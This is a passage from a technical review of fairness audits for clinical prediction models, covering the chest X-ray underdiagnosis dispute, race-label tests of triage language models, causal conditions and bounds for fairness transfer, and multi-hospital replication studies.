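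Even the best possible predictor can perform unequally across groups in any of these settings. Unequal performance therefore shows that scores and outcomes are distributed differently in the groups, but not that the model is bad. If performance is equal on one measure, the distributions may still differ, and the model may still be worse than it could be for one or both groups. Results from a selected dataset may not describe the target population unless we know how the selection worked.

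Pfohl and colleagues suggest adding a controlled comparison. To test whether a different mix of clinical signs explains a model's results for women, an auditor can reweight all patients to match the women's mix and check whether the model then performs as it does for women. The comparison only works for recorded variables. It also can't distinguish a good model from a bad one, because under covariate shift an inaccurate model that ignores sex would pass too.

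Lotfinia and colleagues found that, within hospitals, 59 of their 117 models had a significant AUROC gap between patients with different types of insurance. But the insurance groups also differed in age. Patients aged 60 or over accounted for 81 percent of the X-rays under Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for older people, and 28 percent under Medicaid. When the researchers compared patients of similar age, no significant AUROC gap by insurance remained. The smaller age groups made gaps harder to detect, so this doesn't prove that age explains the whole difference. An auditor whose dataset didn't record age couldn't have made this comparison.

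Hospital records are often missing data. Khaled, Sabir and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging MIMIC Datasets for Better Digital Health*, note that some laboratory tests and treatments appear in fewer than 5 percent of patient encounters in the Boston database. Clinicians order tests for patients they are worried about, so whether a result is missing depends partly on their judgment of who is at risk.

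### The underdiagnosis dispute

Several of these problems came up in an argument about the three X-ray collections. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained one neural network on each collection and another on all three together, and studied their "no finding" predictions. Because "no finding" means the absence of disease, the false positive rate is the share of ill patients whom the model classifies as healthy.

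In Boston, this rate was higher for women, Black and Hispanic patients, patients under 20 and patients on Medicaid. The model also labeled healthy patients as sick less often in these groups, so its errors were skewed toward "healthy" rather than more frequent in both directions. At Stanford, the rate was also highest for women and younger patients. In the NIH data, it was highest for men and patients over 80, though few patients were that old.

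In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied that differences between the groups could produce this pattern without any fault in the model. At Stanford, depending on race, 7 to 9 percent of women over 40 had "no finding", compared with 14 to 21 percent of younger women. A model that uses one threshold for everyone will tend to label more of the younger women healthy, both correctly and incorrectly.

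Their second objection concerns the labels. If doctors underdiagnose some groups, the test data contain the same mistakes as the training data, and an audit can mistake a fair model for an unfair one or the reverse, as in the pneumonia example. Reading the gap as underdiagnosis assumes that the test labels are correct. But then the training labels, which come from the same source, are correct too, and the model can't have learned its bias from them. This is a good argument against biased training labels as the explanation for the gap, but a model could also miss disease in a group because it saw few examples, or because the threshold suits other patients better.

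Mukherjee, Shen and colleagues (2022) raised a related objection in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues published a reply to Bernhardt and colleagues. In their original paper, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already acknowledged that the labels might contain the same bias they were measuring. They had also argued that unequal underdiagnosis harms patients even when it results from differences in disease prevalence. That seems right, but the remedy still depends on the cause. A hospital can adjust thresholds if the mix of patients is responsible, but the images need to be relabeled if the labels are wrong.

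Glocker and colleagues, including Bernhardt and Jones, tested the first objection by resampling the test patients so that race groups matched in age and disease rates. Before resampling, the "no finding" false positive rate for Black patients was 3 points above the 20 percent target at Stanford and 5 points above it in Boston. Afterwards it was close to the target at both sites, which supports the critics. But at Stanford the model was still worse at detecting fluid around the lungs in Black patients. The researchers acknowledge that resampling can't correct wrong labels.

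More recent results don't settle the matter. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports a gap of about 20 points in the same error rate between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40, in a newer kind of model. But it uses the Boston data again, so it would share any labeling problem. Lotfinia and colleagues studied individual findings, where a false positive is a false alarm about disease. When they compared patients at the same hospital with similar ages and the same X-ray view, the race gap in false alarms remained significant in 88 of 117 models, so differences in hospital, age and view probably don't explain the whole gap. The race group with the fewest false alarms also tended to have the most missed findings, which resembles the lean toward "healthy" reported in 2021. Yet no model had a significant race gap in missed findings, or in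 AUROC within either hospital. This pattern fits a threshold that suits some groups better than others, but it could also come from labels that are stricter for some groups.

### Language models and invented patients

Auditors of clinical language models often write a short case description, called a vignette, instead of using patient records. They change only the patient's race or sex and compare the model's answers. Since the versions are otherwise identical, any systematic difference in the answers must come from that change.

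The weakness of vignette audits is that the auditor also chooses the patients. Suppose changing a patient's stated race alters a model's triage decision in 30 percent of borderline cases and never in clear ones. If half the vignettes are borderline, 15 percent of decisions will change. In an emergency department where one case in ten is borderline, only 3 percent will. Vignette writers have good reasons to prefer difficult cases, so their results could easily overstate how often a label changes decisions in practice.

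*Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) used more realistic cases by changing only the race label in 120 real emergency records from Boston. Five language models chose a triage level from 1 (most urgent) to 5 for each version. Between 6 and 11 percent of the answers differed between the Black and white versions. Some differences would appear even without a change of label, because the models' answers vary somewhat from run to run. But chance wouldn't favor either version, and the Black version was rated more urgent 2.4 to 9 times as often as the white version, depending on the model.

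On a more conventional test, which measured error against the triage levels in the records, the same models' average error differed between the Black and white versions by at most 0.034 of a level. An auditor who looked only at accuracy by group would probably have reported no material gap by race.

Changing the race label on a real record tests only how a model responds to the label. Actual Black and white patients may also differ in age, in their illnesses and in how fully staff recorded their symptoms. A model could treat the word "Black" as a reason for urgency and still underestimate how ill Black patients are, if nurses recorded less about them. To find out whether a vignette result carries over, researchers would have to run the same model on vignettes and on unaltered records from each group, and compare the gaps. Wang and colleagues did not make this comparison, since they took all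 their cases from records and assigned the race labels themselves. Their result shows that the models react to race, but a hospital can't use it to predict the size or even the direction of the gap among its own patients.

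## Under what conditions does a fairness result provably carry over?

To know in advance whether a fairness gap will stay the same, an auditor has to specify how the two cohorts differ. Schrouff and colleagues do this with a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Their graph includes the patient's group A, the model's inputs X, the outcome Y, and a variable S that is 0 for patients in the source cohort and 1 for patients in the target cohort.

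An arrow from S to a variable means that the variable may behave differently in the two cohorts, even among patients who are alike in everything that directly causes it. Each kind of distribution shift corresponds to an arrow:

- Demographic shift is an arrow from S to A. The target cohort might be older, for example.
- Covariate shift is an arrow from S to X. The target hospital might use a different scanner, so that the same disease produces a different image.
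- Label shift is an arrow from S to Y. The disease might be more common among patients of the same age and sex, or doctors might diagnose it by different criteria.
- Compound shift is any combination of these arrows. A new scanner might change the images and also attract different patients.

(The previous section used "covariate shift" and "label shift" for differences between groups within one population. Here they are differences between cohorts.)

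The direction of causation between the inputs X and the outcome Y also matters. In many diagnostic tasks, the disease causes the inputs, as when pneumonia causes a shadow on an X-ray. In many risk predictions, the inputs contribute to the outcome, as when smoking contributes to a later stroke.

### Two conditions for an unchanged gap

Let f(x) be 1 if the model flags a patient with inputs x and 0 if it doesn't. In group a of cohort s, the share of patients flagged is

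**share flagged = sum over all x of f(x) × P(x | a, s)**

where P(x | a, s) is the share of the group's patients who have inputs x. The model is the same in both cohorts, so f(x) is too. If P(x | a, s) is also the same, then every term in the sum is unchanged and the model flags the same share of the group. So if the inputs are independent of S given the group, the demographic parity gap can't change.

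The true positive rate has the same form, but it counts only patients with the outcome:

**true positive rate = sum over all x of f(x) × P(x | Y = 1, a, s)**

For the false positive rate, the condition is the same with Y = 0 in place of Y = 1. If the inputs are independent of S given both group and outcome, neither rate can change in any group, so the equalized odds gap can't change either. *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (Singh et al., 2019) uses both conditions to design models that stay fair in new settings.

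These conditions preserve a gap of any size, so a 12-point gap stays at 12 points. A gap can also persist when the conditions don't hold, because changes in the inputs may cancel out or affect only inputs that the model hardly uses.

The pneumonia model from earlier, which flags 80 percent of patients with the disease and 10 percent of those without, meets the condition for equalized odds but not the one for demographic parity. At hospital A it flags 24 percent of both men and women. At hospital B, where fewer women have pneumonia, it still flags 24 percent of men but only 13.5 percent of women.

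The following table lists what the two conditions guarantee will stay the same in the simplest graphs, in which group affects both inputs and outcome.

| Arrow from S to | Diagnosis (disease causes inputs) | Risk prediction (inputs contribute to outcome) |
|---|---|---|
| Group | Both gaps; risk for given inputs and group | Both gaps; risk for given inputs and group |
| Inputs | Nothing | Risk for given inputs and group |
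| Outcome | Equalized odds gap | Demographic parity gap |
| Several of these | Only what every arrow involved preserves | Only what every arrow involved preserves |

To see the reason for the entry on label shift in risk prediction, suppose the target hospital has better treatments, so fewer patients with the same inputs die. The model flags the same share of each group as before, which preserves the demographic parity gap. But the mix of patients who die is different from that at the source hospital, so the model may flag a larger or smaller share of them.

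The table's guarantee for demographic shift applies only if the groups change in size while the mix of patients within each group stays the same. If an audit uses the age band "65 and over" and patients in their late eighties make up more of that band in the target cohort, the guarantee no longer applies.

### When only the base rates change

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, worked out what happens when each group's base rate may change by a different amount but the inputs stay the same for given group and outcome. True positive rates, false positive rates and each group's AUROC then carry over exactly. The share flagged does not, because it depends on the base rate p:

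**share flagged = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR**

They proved that a model that is better than chance in both groups can't satisfy demographic parity under two different sets of base rates, unless the changes in the two groups balance. For a model with equal error rates in both groups, such as the pneumonia model, the changes balance only if the base rates of men and women move by the same number of percentage points.

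In the simulation, the equalized odds gap stayed at about 0.03 however far the base rates moved, while the demographic parity gap rose from near zero to more than 0.2. Other experiments resampled real income data. All these cohorts were constructed to satisfy the paper's assumption, so the results confirm the algebra but don't show how often two hospitals satisfy it.

The target hospital can violate this assumption. If women there seek help earlier in the illness, their pneumonia produces fainter signs, and the model will miss more of it. Selective testing also violates the assumption. In the earlier example, doctors scanned few women with faint signs, so the women with confirmed pneumonia had more obvious signs than women with pneumonia in general.

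### Stable risks, average errors and calibration

Suppose instead that patients with the same inputs and group have the same risk in both cohorts (formally, Y is independent of S given X and A). The model's error rate for patients with a given set of inputs and group is then the same in both cohorts. Its average error can still change, because the average depends on how common each set of inputs is.

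For example, the mortality model from earlier doesn't flag women who score 0.1. Ten percent of them die, so its error rate for that group is 10 percent. It flags women who score 0.3 or 0.6, and its error rates for those groups are the shares who survive, 70 and 40 percent. At hospital A, 60 percent of women score 0.1, 30 percent score 0.3 and 10 percent score 0.6, so the average error is 31 percent. At hospital B the shares are 80, 15 and 5 percent, and the average error is 20.5 percent. The men's error is 31 percent at both hospitals. An auditor who compared accuracy would therefore conclude that the model works better for women than for men at hospital B, even though it misses more than half of the women who die there.

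Stable risks don't guarantee calibration within groups either. Suppose a model gives a risk of 10 percent to some women with kidney disease, whose true risk is 15 percent, and to some without it, whose true risk is 5 percent. If the two kinds are equally common in the source cohort, 10 percent is right on average. If three-quarters of these women have kidney disease in the target cohort, their average risk is 12.5 percent. For calibration to carry over, patients with the same score and group must have the same average risk in both cohorts. Stable risks guarantee this only if the model doesn't give the same score to patients in the same group whose true risks differ.

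When only the base rates change, as in Asiaee and Aryan's setting, calibration fails in a way that a simple formula can repair. For each group,

**new odds = old odds × (target base-rate odds ÷ source base-rate odds)**

where the odds of a probability q are q/(1 − q). The pneumonia model gave flagged women a probability of 67 percent, or odds of 2. The women's base rate fell from 20 to 5 percent, so their base-rate odds fell from 0.25 to 0.053. The new odds are 0.42, which is a probability of 30 percent, the true figure at hospital B. The formula works if the model was calibrated within groups at the source and someone knows the target base rate in each group.

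### A test for each arrow

Schrouff and colleagues devised a statistical test for whether an arrow from S is present. It requires a causal graph, the source data and a small target dataset with outcomes:

1. Choose a variable, such as the diagnosis, and find its direct causes in the graph, such as age and sex.
2. Train a classifier to guess from those causes alone which cohort a patient belongs to.
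3. Use the classifier's output to weight the patients so that the causes have the same distribution in both cohorts. If one cohort has more older patients, each of them counts for less.
4. Compare the weighted average of the variable between the cohorts with a t-test, and combine the results over many random resamples.

If the averages differ significantly, the variable's causes don't fully explain the difference between the two cohorts, so the researchers add an arrow from S to that variable. An image has too many pixels to test one by one, so they first reduce it to the output of a model that predicts the diagnosis.

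They checked the method on their dermatology data. When they compared the source data with itself, between 2 and 8.5 percent of tests detected a difference, close to the 5 percent expected by chance. When they removed many younger acne patients from one copy of the data, the test correctly detected changes in age and in acne and no change in the images. When they drastically changed the data by shuffling the diagnoses, the test detected a difference in 19 of 27 conditions, although some conditions may have been about as common after the shuffle as before.

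### From the United States to Colombia

Schrouff and colleagues applied the tests to their skin-condition model and their model of long intensive care stays. The table gives each model's percentage accuracy by age, and the figures for the skin model are top-three accuracy.

| Age | Skin model, US | Skin model, Colombia | Stay model, general units | Stay model, cardiac units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
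| 18–29 | 88.5 | 81.9 | 84.0 | 82.5 |
| 30–44 | 88.4 | 80.2 | 82.8 | 84.2 |
| 45–64 | 88.9 | 74.7 | 78.8 | 83.2 |
| 65–89 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 76.6 | 77.2 |

The skin model became less accurate for every adult age group in Colombia. Its accuracy fell by about 7 points among the youngest adults and 19 among the oldest, so its age gap grew from 1.05 to 12.86 points. These figures leave out 544 children in the Colombian data, for whom the model was right 85 percent of the time. The source data included only adults.

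Someone who reused the US audit would have been badly wrong about age but roughly right about sex. The gap between women and men was 1.2 points in the United States and 0.8 points in the opposite direction in Colombia. The largest gap across three bands of skin type was also similar, at 6 points in the source data and 5.5 in the target data, although the band with the darkest skin had only 53 patients in the source data.

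The tests found a compound shift involving all three arrows. Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 compared with 40. Three of the 27 conditions still differed in frequency after weighting by age and sex, and the images still differed after weighting by diagnosis as well. For example, among women over 65 with one common type of benign growth, the median case had three photographs in the United States and five in Colombia.

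The mix of conditions can't explain the whole change. The model's accuracy for that same growth rose with age in Colombia but not in the United States, though there were few patients.

The researchers also tested the model on 21,661 cases from skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand. It was correct for 87.5 percent of the youngest adults and 66.2 percent of the oldest, a gap of about 21 points. After they retrained the model with these cases added, the largest age gap in Colombia was still 11.4 points.

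### From general to cardiac intensive care

The researchers trained the stay model on 17,641 patients in general units and applied it to 10,442 patients in cardiac units of the same Boston hospital. The accuracy gap between men and women grew from about 1 point to 2.7. The age gap stayed at about 7 points, but the table shows the reversal for patients aged 45 to 64. That reversal may explain why the correction for equalized odds worked in the general units but tripled the gap in the cardiac units.

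Correcting for demographic parity didn't help in the cardiac units either. The correction brought the parity gap almost to zero in the source cohort, but in the target cohort the gap went from 0.066 to 0.078, a rise well within the variation between repeated training runs. Schrouff and colleagues argue that a correction made on source data provably carries over only in special cases, mostly when the shift between cohorts is demographic.

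It is less clear that equalized odds failed to carry over before anyone applied a correction. The main text lists it among the properties that did not transfer, but the appendix reports no significant difference in equalized odds between the two cohorts, by age or by sex.

The tests again found a compound shift. The cardiac patients were older, and 65 percent of them were men, compared with 50 percent in the general units. Five of 30 pre-existing illnesses differed in frequency after weighting by age and sex, and treatments differed too. The likely common cause is the reason for admission, which influences everything else in the graph but was not recorded.

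### What a test result can establish

The tests found no significant arrow from S to laboratory results and vital signs (p = 0.45) or to length of stay (p = 0.18). This evidence doesn't support the appendix's headings, which state that the type of unit "does not affect" either variable. From age, sex, illnesses and treatments, a classifier could guess the type of unit correctly for 87 percent of patients, so few patients in one cohort had close counterparts in the other. The weights therefore vary so much that the tests could miss even a substantial difference. The researchers acknowledge that the length-of-stay test may have had too little power, and they recommend using the method to find problems rather than to establish that a variable is stable.

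Small subgroups make this worse. The comparison of photographs above used 61 American and 18 Colombian cases. To illustrate length of stay, the researchers compared 55 older men in the general units with 16 in the cardiac units, all of whom had a solid tumor and were receiving drugs to support their blood pressure. With 16 patients, a share of 50 percent has a margin of error of almost 25 percentage points in either direction.

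The test also compares only averages, so it will usually miss a difference in spread if a laboratory value has the same mean in both cohorts. A model that flags extreme values would still treat the two cohorts differently.

A significant test result shows that a guarantee doesn't apply, but not that the gap has changed, or by how much. For example, the sex gap in the skin model stayed small even though the shift affected every part of the graph. With enough patients, a test will also detect differences too small to matter.

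All these results depend on the graph, which the researchers drew themselves and describe as "purely illustrative". In the dermatology graph, the disease causes the image. But the recorded diagnosis came mostly from clinicians, and if they made it by looking at the photographs, the image is a direct cause of the label and the test would need different weights. Schrouff and colleagues treat the recorded diagnosis as a good approximation to the true disease, which may be reasonable, but the test can't check it.

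Jones and Glocker point out that one can always construct opposing causal models that fit the same data equally well, and that a fairness measure may be appropriate under one and inappropriate under the other. They call this the "no fair lunch" problem. An auditor therefore has to justify the chosen causal model with knowledge of how the hospital works, such as who gets referred and who assigns the labels.

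### Building a model from stable inputs

Singh and colleagues use the conditions to build a new model instead of auditing an old one. Their algorithm starts from a causal graph that includes the expected shifts. It searches every subset of the inputs, starting with the one that predicts best in the source data, for one that meets two requirements in the graph: the risk for given inputs must not depend on the cohort, and the condition for the chosen fairness measure must hold. It then trains a model on that subset with a fairness constraint. If no subset qualifies, it returns no model.

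Their first example, a simulated flu test, shows that a model's accuracy can be stable across sites while the model is still unfair. The test uses age group, exposure to the virus and body temperature. Some sites measure temperature well and others rely on patients to report it, so the algorithm drops temperature. Without it, the model's accuracy was stable across sites, but its equalized odds gap was larger than before. The gap became small only when they added the fairness constraint.

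They also tried the method on acute kidney injury, using about 24,000 intensive care patients from Boston. They created the shift by removing half of the women from the source data and deleting a blood test for half of the target patients. The algorithm then excluded that test from the model. The fairness constraint reduced the violation of equalized odds in the target data by 47 percent and lowered a standard measure of predictive performance by 0.8 percent. They call this preliminary evidence and note that the artificial missing values make it hard to separate the effect of their method from the effect of how they filled in those values.

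If the graph is right, the method needs no target data and its guarantee is exact. But nobody can check the assumptions, apart from the condition for demographic parity, without outcomes from the target cohort. The method also fails in many realistic cases. Schrouff and colleagues worked out that in a simple diagnostic task, covariate shift would leave only the patient's demographics as inputs, and label shift would leave none. For their own intensive care model, no observed variable qualified.

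### Bounds on the size of a change

When the conditions don't hold exactly, a bound can still limit how much the gap might grow. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, derived several. If the risk for given inputs and group stays the same, and there are two groups, the demographic parity gap satisfies

**target gap ≤ source gap + sum over groups of √(b × (1 − b) × V)**

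Here b is the share of the group that the model flags in the source cohort. V measures how much the group's inputs have changed. Each set of inputs has a ratio, which is its frequency in the target cohort divided by its frequency in the source cohort. V is the variance of that ratio among the source patients, and it is zero if the frequencies have not changed.

For the mortality model, we can take the score as the only input. Women who score 0.1 are 1.33 times as common at hospital B as at hospital A, and women with higher scores are half as common, so V is 0.167. The model flagged 40 percent of women at hospital A, so b is 0.4 and the women's term is √(0.24 × 0.167) = 0.2. The distribution of men's scores is the same at both hospitals, so their term is 0 and the bound is 20 points. The actual gap is also 20 points, because the model flags 40 percent of men and 20 percent of women at hospital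 B.

The bound is rarely this tight, because V also counts changes that don't affect the flags. Suppose the model's inputs record which of two laboratory forms the staff used, but the form has no effect on the score. Staff used the newer form for half of the women at hospital A and 90 percent of those at hospital B, whatever their score. The bound rises from 20 to 47 points, though the model flags the same women. Hospital records contain thousands of such variables. Estimating V also requires the inputs of target patients, and anyone who has those can run the model and count the flags directly.

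For a shift in base rates with stable signs, Chen and colleagues proved a simpler bound. With two groups, it is

**target gap ≤ source gap + sum over groups of B × |TPR − FPR|**

where B is the largest change expected in the group's base rate. The error rates come from the source audit, so the auditor needs only a limit on how far each base rate might move. For the pneumonia model, the women's base rate falls by 15 points and the men's stays the same. The bound is 0.15 × 0.7, or 10.5 points, which is exactly the gap that opens. But if the men's base rate also fell by 15 points, the bound would be 21 points while the true gap would be zero, because the formula ignores the direction of the changes. An auditor who knows the new base rates should use Asiaee and Aryan's exact formula instead.

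A gap in true positive rates can't change under this kind of shift. It can change when the mix of patients changes but the risk for given inputs stays the same. For that case, Chen and colleagues bound the gap by finding the highest and lowest true positive rate each group could have. If the men's rate must lie between 65 and 75 percent and the women's between 45 and 75 percent, the gap can't exceed 30 points. Finding those limits is hard because it requires the risk for every set of inputs and a limit on how far the inputs can shift, and they concede that the resulting formula is not easy to interpret.

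They compared the bounds with US census data on about 1.6 million people, using models that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. When they moved a model between states, the demographic parity bound was useful only for some thresholds. When they moved it from 2014 to 2018, the base-rate bound was too high but of the right order of magnitude. They didn't test the bounds on clinical data. They note that an auditor can handle a compound shift by applying one bound after the other only if the auditor knows about the distribution in between. Both of Schrouff and colleagues' medical examples were compound shifts.

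Schumann, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Machine Learning Fairness across Domains*, proved a bound that doesn't depend on the type of shift. For the gap in false positive rates between two groups, it is

**target gap ≤ source gap + ½d₀ + ½d₁ + 8 × √((2D × ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m) + λ₀ + λ₁**

For each group, the terms d₀ and d₁ measure how easily a classifier can tell source patients from target patients among those without the outcome. D is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the type of model is. The number of patients sampled from each group in each cohort is m, and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. The λ terms measure the combined error of the best single model on both cohorts. They are zero here because a model that flags nobody makes no mistakes about patients without the outcome.

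The square-root term makes the bound useless for most audits. A linear model with nine inputs has a VC dimension of 10. With 10,000 patients without the outcome from each group in each cohort, and a 5 percent chance that the bound fails, that term alone is 114 percentage points, though no gap can exceed 100. Reducing it to 5 points would take more than 8 million patients per group and cohort. The bound also requires target patients with known outcomes, and an auditor who has those can measure the gap directly. With 10,000 of them in each group and false positive rates near 10 percent, the measurement would be accurate to within about one point.

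For equalized odds, the bound also compares patients with the outcome, the square-root term doubles, and the λ terms no longer vanish. Schumann and colleagues plotted the simpler bound, without its square-root term, against a synthetic example and found it close to the observed gap only when the shift was small. The bound has been more useful as a guide to training. It suggests making the model's representations of source and target patients similar within each group and outcome separately, so that a large group can't mask a mismatch in a small one.

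### Recent guarantees without a known target

Newer work tries to guarantee fairness before anyone has seen the target cohort. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) defines fairness as the stability of a model's predictions when the distribution of groups varies. A model trained to be stable in this way has a fairness guarantee for every demographic composition. The guarantee covers hospitals with different proportions of each group, but a new scanner or a different way of assigning diagnoses would need a separate argument.

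Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, instead calculate the largest gap possible in any population within a chosen distance of the audit data. In the simplest version, each patient's inputs can move by at most a fixed amount, called the radius. Only patients close enough to the threshold for such a move to change their flag can then alter the gap.

Suppose the pneumonia model flags 80 percent of women with the disease and 80 percent of men with it. Among women with pneumonia, 5 percent are flagged but would lose the flag if their inputs moved by the radius. Among men with pneumonia, 4 percent are unflagged but would gain a flag if their inputs moved by the same amount. In the worst case, the women's true positive rate falls to 75 percent and the men's rises to 84 percent, so the gap could reach 9 points. The calculation needs only the source data, the model and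 the radius.

Ehyaei and colleagues hold group sizes and base rates fixed and assume that the recorded groups and outcomes are correct. Fixing base rates matters little for equalized odds, which doesn't depend on them directly, but it rules out the most obvious reason demographic parity would change. Fairness is also hard to certify for small groups. A quick version of the bound divides the share of all patients who are near the threshold by the share who belong to the smaller of the two sets being compared. If half of hospital B's patients are women and 5 percent of the women have pneumonia, women with pneumonia make up 2.5 percent of all patients. With 1 percent of patients near the threshold, the quick bound then allows a gap of 40 points.

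They tested the method on applications for home equity credit. In 10,000 repetitions, they trained a model on 1,000 applications, calculated the worst case for a radius of 0.01 and compared it with the gap in the full dataset. The worst case was usually larger than the gap, as it should be. But each sample came from the dataset it was compared with, so the experiment tested protection against sampling error, not against a new population. To use the method for another hospital, an auditor would have to choose a radius large enough to include that hospital's patients, and can't determine that radius from the source data.

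## What happened when models built on hospital records were audited at other hospitals or in later years?

The conditions that guarantee an unchanged gap rarely hold in full, so researchers have to repeat the audit on patients from another hospital or a later year. When they did this for models built on hospital records, some gaps changed and others stayed the same. In several studies, so few patients in the smaller group had the outcome that it is hard to tell whether the gap changed.

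### Mortality models at ten hospitals

Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (*Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, 2022) used eICU, a public database of intensive care stays at 208 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015. They trained a separate mortality model at each of the ten hospitals with the most stays, using the patient's age, whether the stay was for planned surgery, and 12 measurements from the first 24 hours, such as blood pressure. They tested each model at the other nine hospitals. They drew 1,631 patients from each hospital so that sample size would not affect the comparison, and made 100 such random draws for every pair of hospitals.

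The audit compared the false negative rate, the share of deaths the model missed, between a minority group of African American, Hispanic and Asian patients and a majority group of all other patients. The median gap was about 9 percentage points, and the middle half of the gaps lay between 4.6 and 16.8 points. The model missed a larger share of deaths in the minority group for some pairs of hospitals and in the majority group for others.

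The usual checks, AUROC and calibration, did not track the fairness gap. AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.83 in the middle half of the tests. Singh and colleagues conclude that auditors must check fairness separately from both.

The 9-point figure depends on the study's coarse grouping of patients by race, which the researchers acknowledge. This grouping can hide gaps between the groups it combines. The mix of patients in the "minority" group also differs between hospitals, so part of a change in the gap could come from comparing different people.

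The second is the decision threshold, which they set at the test hospital's own death rate. The model flagged everyone with a predicted risk above 4 percent where 4 percent of patients died, and above 9 percent where 9 percent died. This is a realistic way to use a model, since a hospital can know its past death rate. But only the scoring method stayed the same across hospitals, while the threshold for flagging patients changed. A hospital that kept the developer's threshold could see quite different fairness gaps.

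Chance could also account for much of the 9 points. If 6.5 percent of the 1,631 patients die and 15 percent of those deaths are in the minority group, there are 16 deaths in the minority group and 90 in the majority group. About half of such samples would show a gap of 8 points or more even if the model's underlying false negative rate were 30 percent in both groups. One of the ten hospitals had only 74 minority patients. At death rates typical of these hospitals, three to seven of those patients would have died, so each missed death would move the group's false negative rate by 14 to 33 points.

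Singh and colleagues then pooled the hospitals into four US regions and tested models from each region in the others. The median gap fell from 9 points to 4. Training on more varied hospitals may have helped, but the sample also grew from 1,631 patients to 5,000. If the original gaps had been pure noise, the larger sample alone would have cut the median to about 5 points.

The researchers say that pooling "does not alleviate" the disparities, citing gaps of 6 points when models moved from the Midwest to the West and 8 points from the Northeast to the West. However, the 95 percent confidence intervals for these gaps run from −8 to 17 and from −4 to 20. The researchers also report a very small p-value, but its calculation appears to treat 100 overlapping draws from the same patients as independent evidence.

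So the study shows that an audit at a new hospital can easily find a gap of 9 points in either direction, but it is weaker evidence that the underlying gaps differ that much. The same caution applies to the finding that AUROC and calibration didn't predict the gap, because neither could have predicted whatever part of it was noise.

### From Boston to Stanford

Röösli and colleagues audited the Boston mortality model on Boston patients, then unchanged on Stanford patients, and again after retraining it at Stanford. They compared groups by AUROC and by the area under the precision-recall curve. The second measure summarizes, across all thresholds, the share of deaths the model flags and the share of its alarms that are correct. It tends to be higher in groups with higher death rates, so the fairest comparisons are between groups with similar rates.

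| | Boston model in Boston | Boston model at Stanford | Model retrained at Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicaid compared with private insurance | Worse | No clear difference | Worse |
| Deaths among Medicaid patients | About 24 | About 104 | About 15 |
| Black compared with white patients | Worse | Much worse | Much worse |
| Deaths among Black patients | About 30 | About 33 | About 4 |

The Stanford cohort had 354 stays by Black patients, of which about 33 (9.3 percent) ended in death. The counts in the first and last columns are rougher because they were calculated by estimating the size of each test set from the published confidence intervals, then multiplying by each group's share of stays and its death rate.

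The Medicaid result is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to reuse an audit. Medicaid patients' disadvantage in Boston disappeared at Stanford but returned after retraining. If Stanford had relied on its own audit of the Boston model, it would have missed the problem in the retrained one. Death rates don't explain the Boston gap, because Medicaid and privately insured patients there died at almost the same rate, 8.5 and 8.3 percent. But the largest sample, with about 104 deaths, was the one that showed no difference, so the gap may have been small from the start.

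The result for Black patients is more convincing, because two separate samples of about 30 deaths, from opposite coasts, show the same pattern. The retrained model adds almost no evidence, since its result is based on about four deaths. Röösli and colleagues suggest that the small number of Black patients in the data may be part of the problem, but it can't be the whole explanation. The Boston cohort had more stays by Black patients (2,016) than by Hispanic (679) or Asian (492) patients, yet at Stanford the Boston model worked slightly better for Hispanic and Asian patients than for white patients.

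Whether the audit's findings on sex carried over from Boston to Stanford depended on the measure. The Boston model ranked women and men about equally well at both hospitals, so that part of the audit carried over. But at Stanford the model underestimated women's risk more than men's, which it had not done in Boston. Differences in death rates may explain this. In Boston, 13.5 percent of women's stays and 13 percent of men's ended in death, compared with 11.6 and 9.2 percent at Stanford. A model trained on nearly equal death rates would probably not reproduce the larger difference.

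### A small audit at home and a large one elsewhere

The opioid model of Naderalvojoud and colleagues, which predicts who will still receive new prescriptions three to six months after surgery, seemed to lose its fairness when it left Stanford. On held-out Stanford patients, its AUROC was 0.74 overall and did not differ between groups. On 397,150 patients in the veterans' health system, AUROC fell to 0.70 and several gaps appeared:

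| Groups compared among veterans | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Hispanic / non-Hispanic | 0.68 / 0.70 |
| With depression / without | 0.68 / 0.69 |
| Severe / mild other illness | 0.69 / 0.71 |
| Earlier opioid use / none | 0.63 / 0.68 |

All of these differences were statistically significant. But only about 1,200 of the 8,301 patients in the Stanford test set had the outcome, compared with about 136,000 of the veterans. A gap of one or two points would have been hard to detect at Stanford. "Equal across groups" there therefore means only that no difference was detected, and the small gaps among veterans may also have existed at Stanford.

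The gap by earlier opioid use is larger, and the base rates also change substantially. Naderalvojoud and colleagues calculated the threshold at which flagging everyone stops being worthwhile, weighing correct flags against false alarms. By the usual formula, this threshold equals the group's base rate. For patients with earlier opioid use, this threshold rose from about 20 percent at Stanford to about 50 percent among veterans, so one that suited this group at Stanford would make little sense for the same group among veterans.

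Retraining on veterans' data raised the overall AUROC to 0.82, but a gap by earlier opioid use remained. A second model, which used a different learning algorithm with the same inputs, had larger gaps among veterans than the first by sex and obesity and smaller ones by ethnicity and depression. A hospital that buys a similar model from another vendor therefore can't assume it has the same gaps, even if both vendors used the same patients for training.

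### Ten years of operations

A model that stays in one health system is also applied to new patients every year. Davis and colleagues trained their three surgical models, which predict death, readmission and pneumonia, on veterans' operations from 2013 and then audited them every quarter from 2014 to 2023. The whole study covered 1.74 million operations. Over that time, women's share of operations rose from 7.6 to 11.5 percent, and the readmission rate fell from 9.3 to 7.3 percent.

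The researchers kept two versions of each model. They left one unchanged, and a monitoring system recalibrated the other whenever its predicted probabilities drifted too far from the actual outcomes. The system recalibrated the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times.

| Gap | Model left alone | Recalibrated model |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission: accuracy by sex | Widened | Returned to about its 2013 size |
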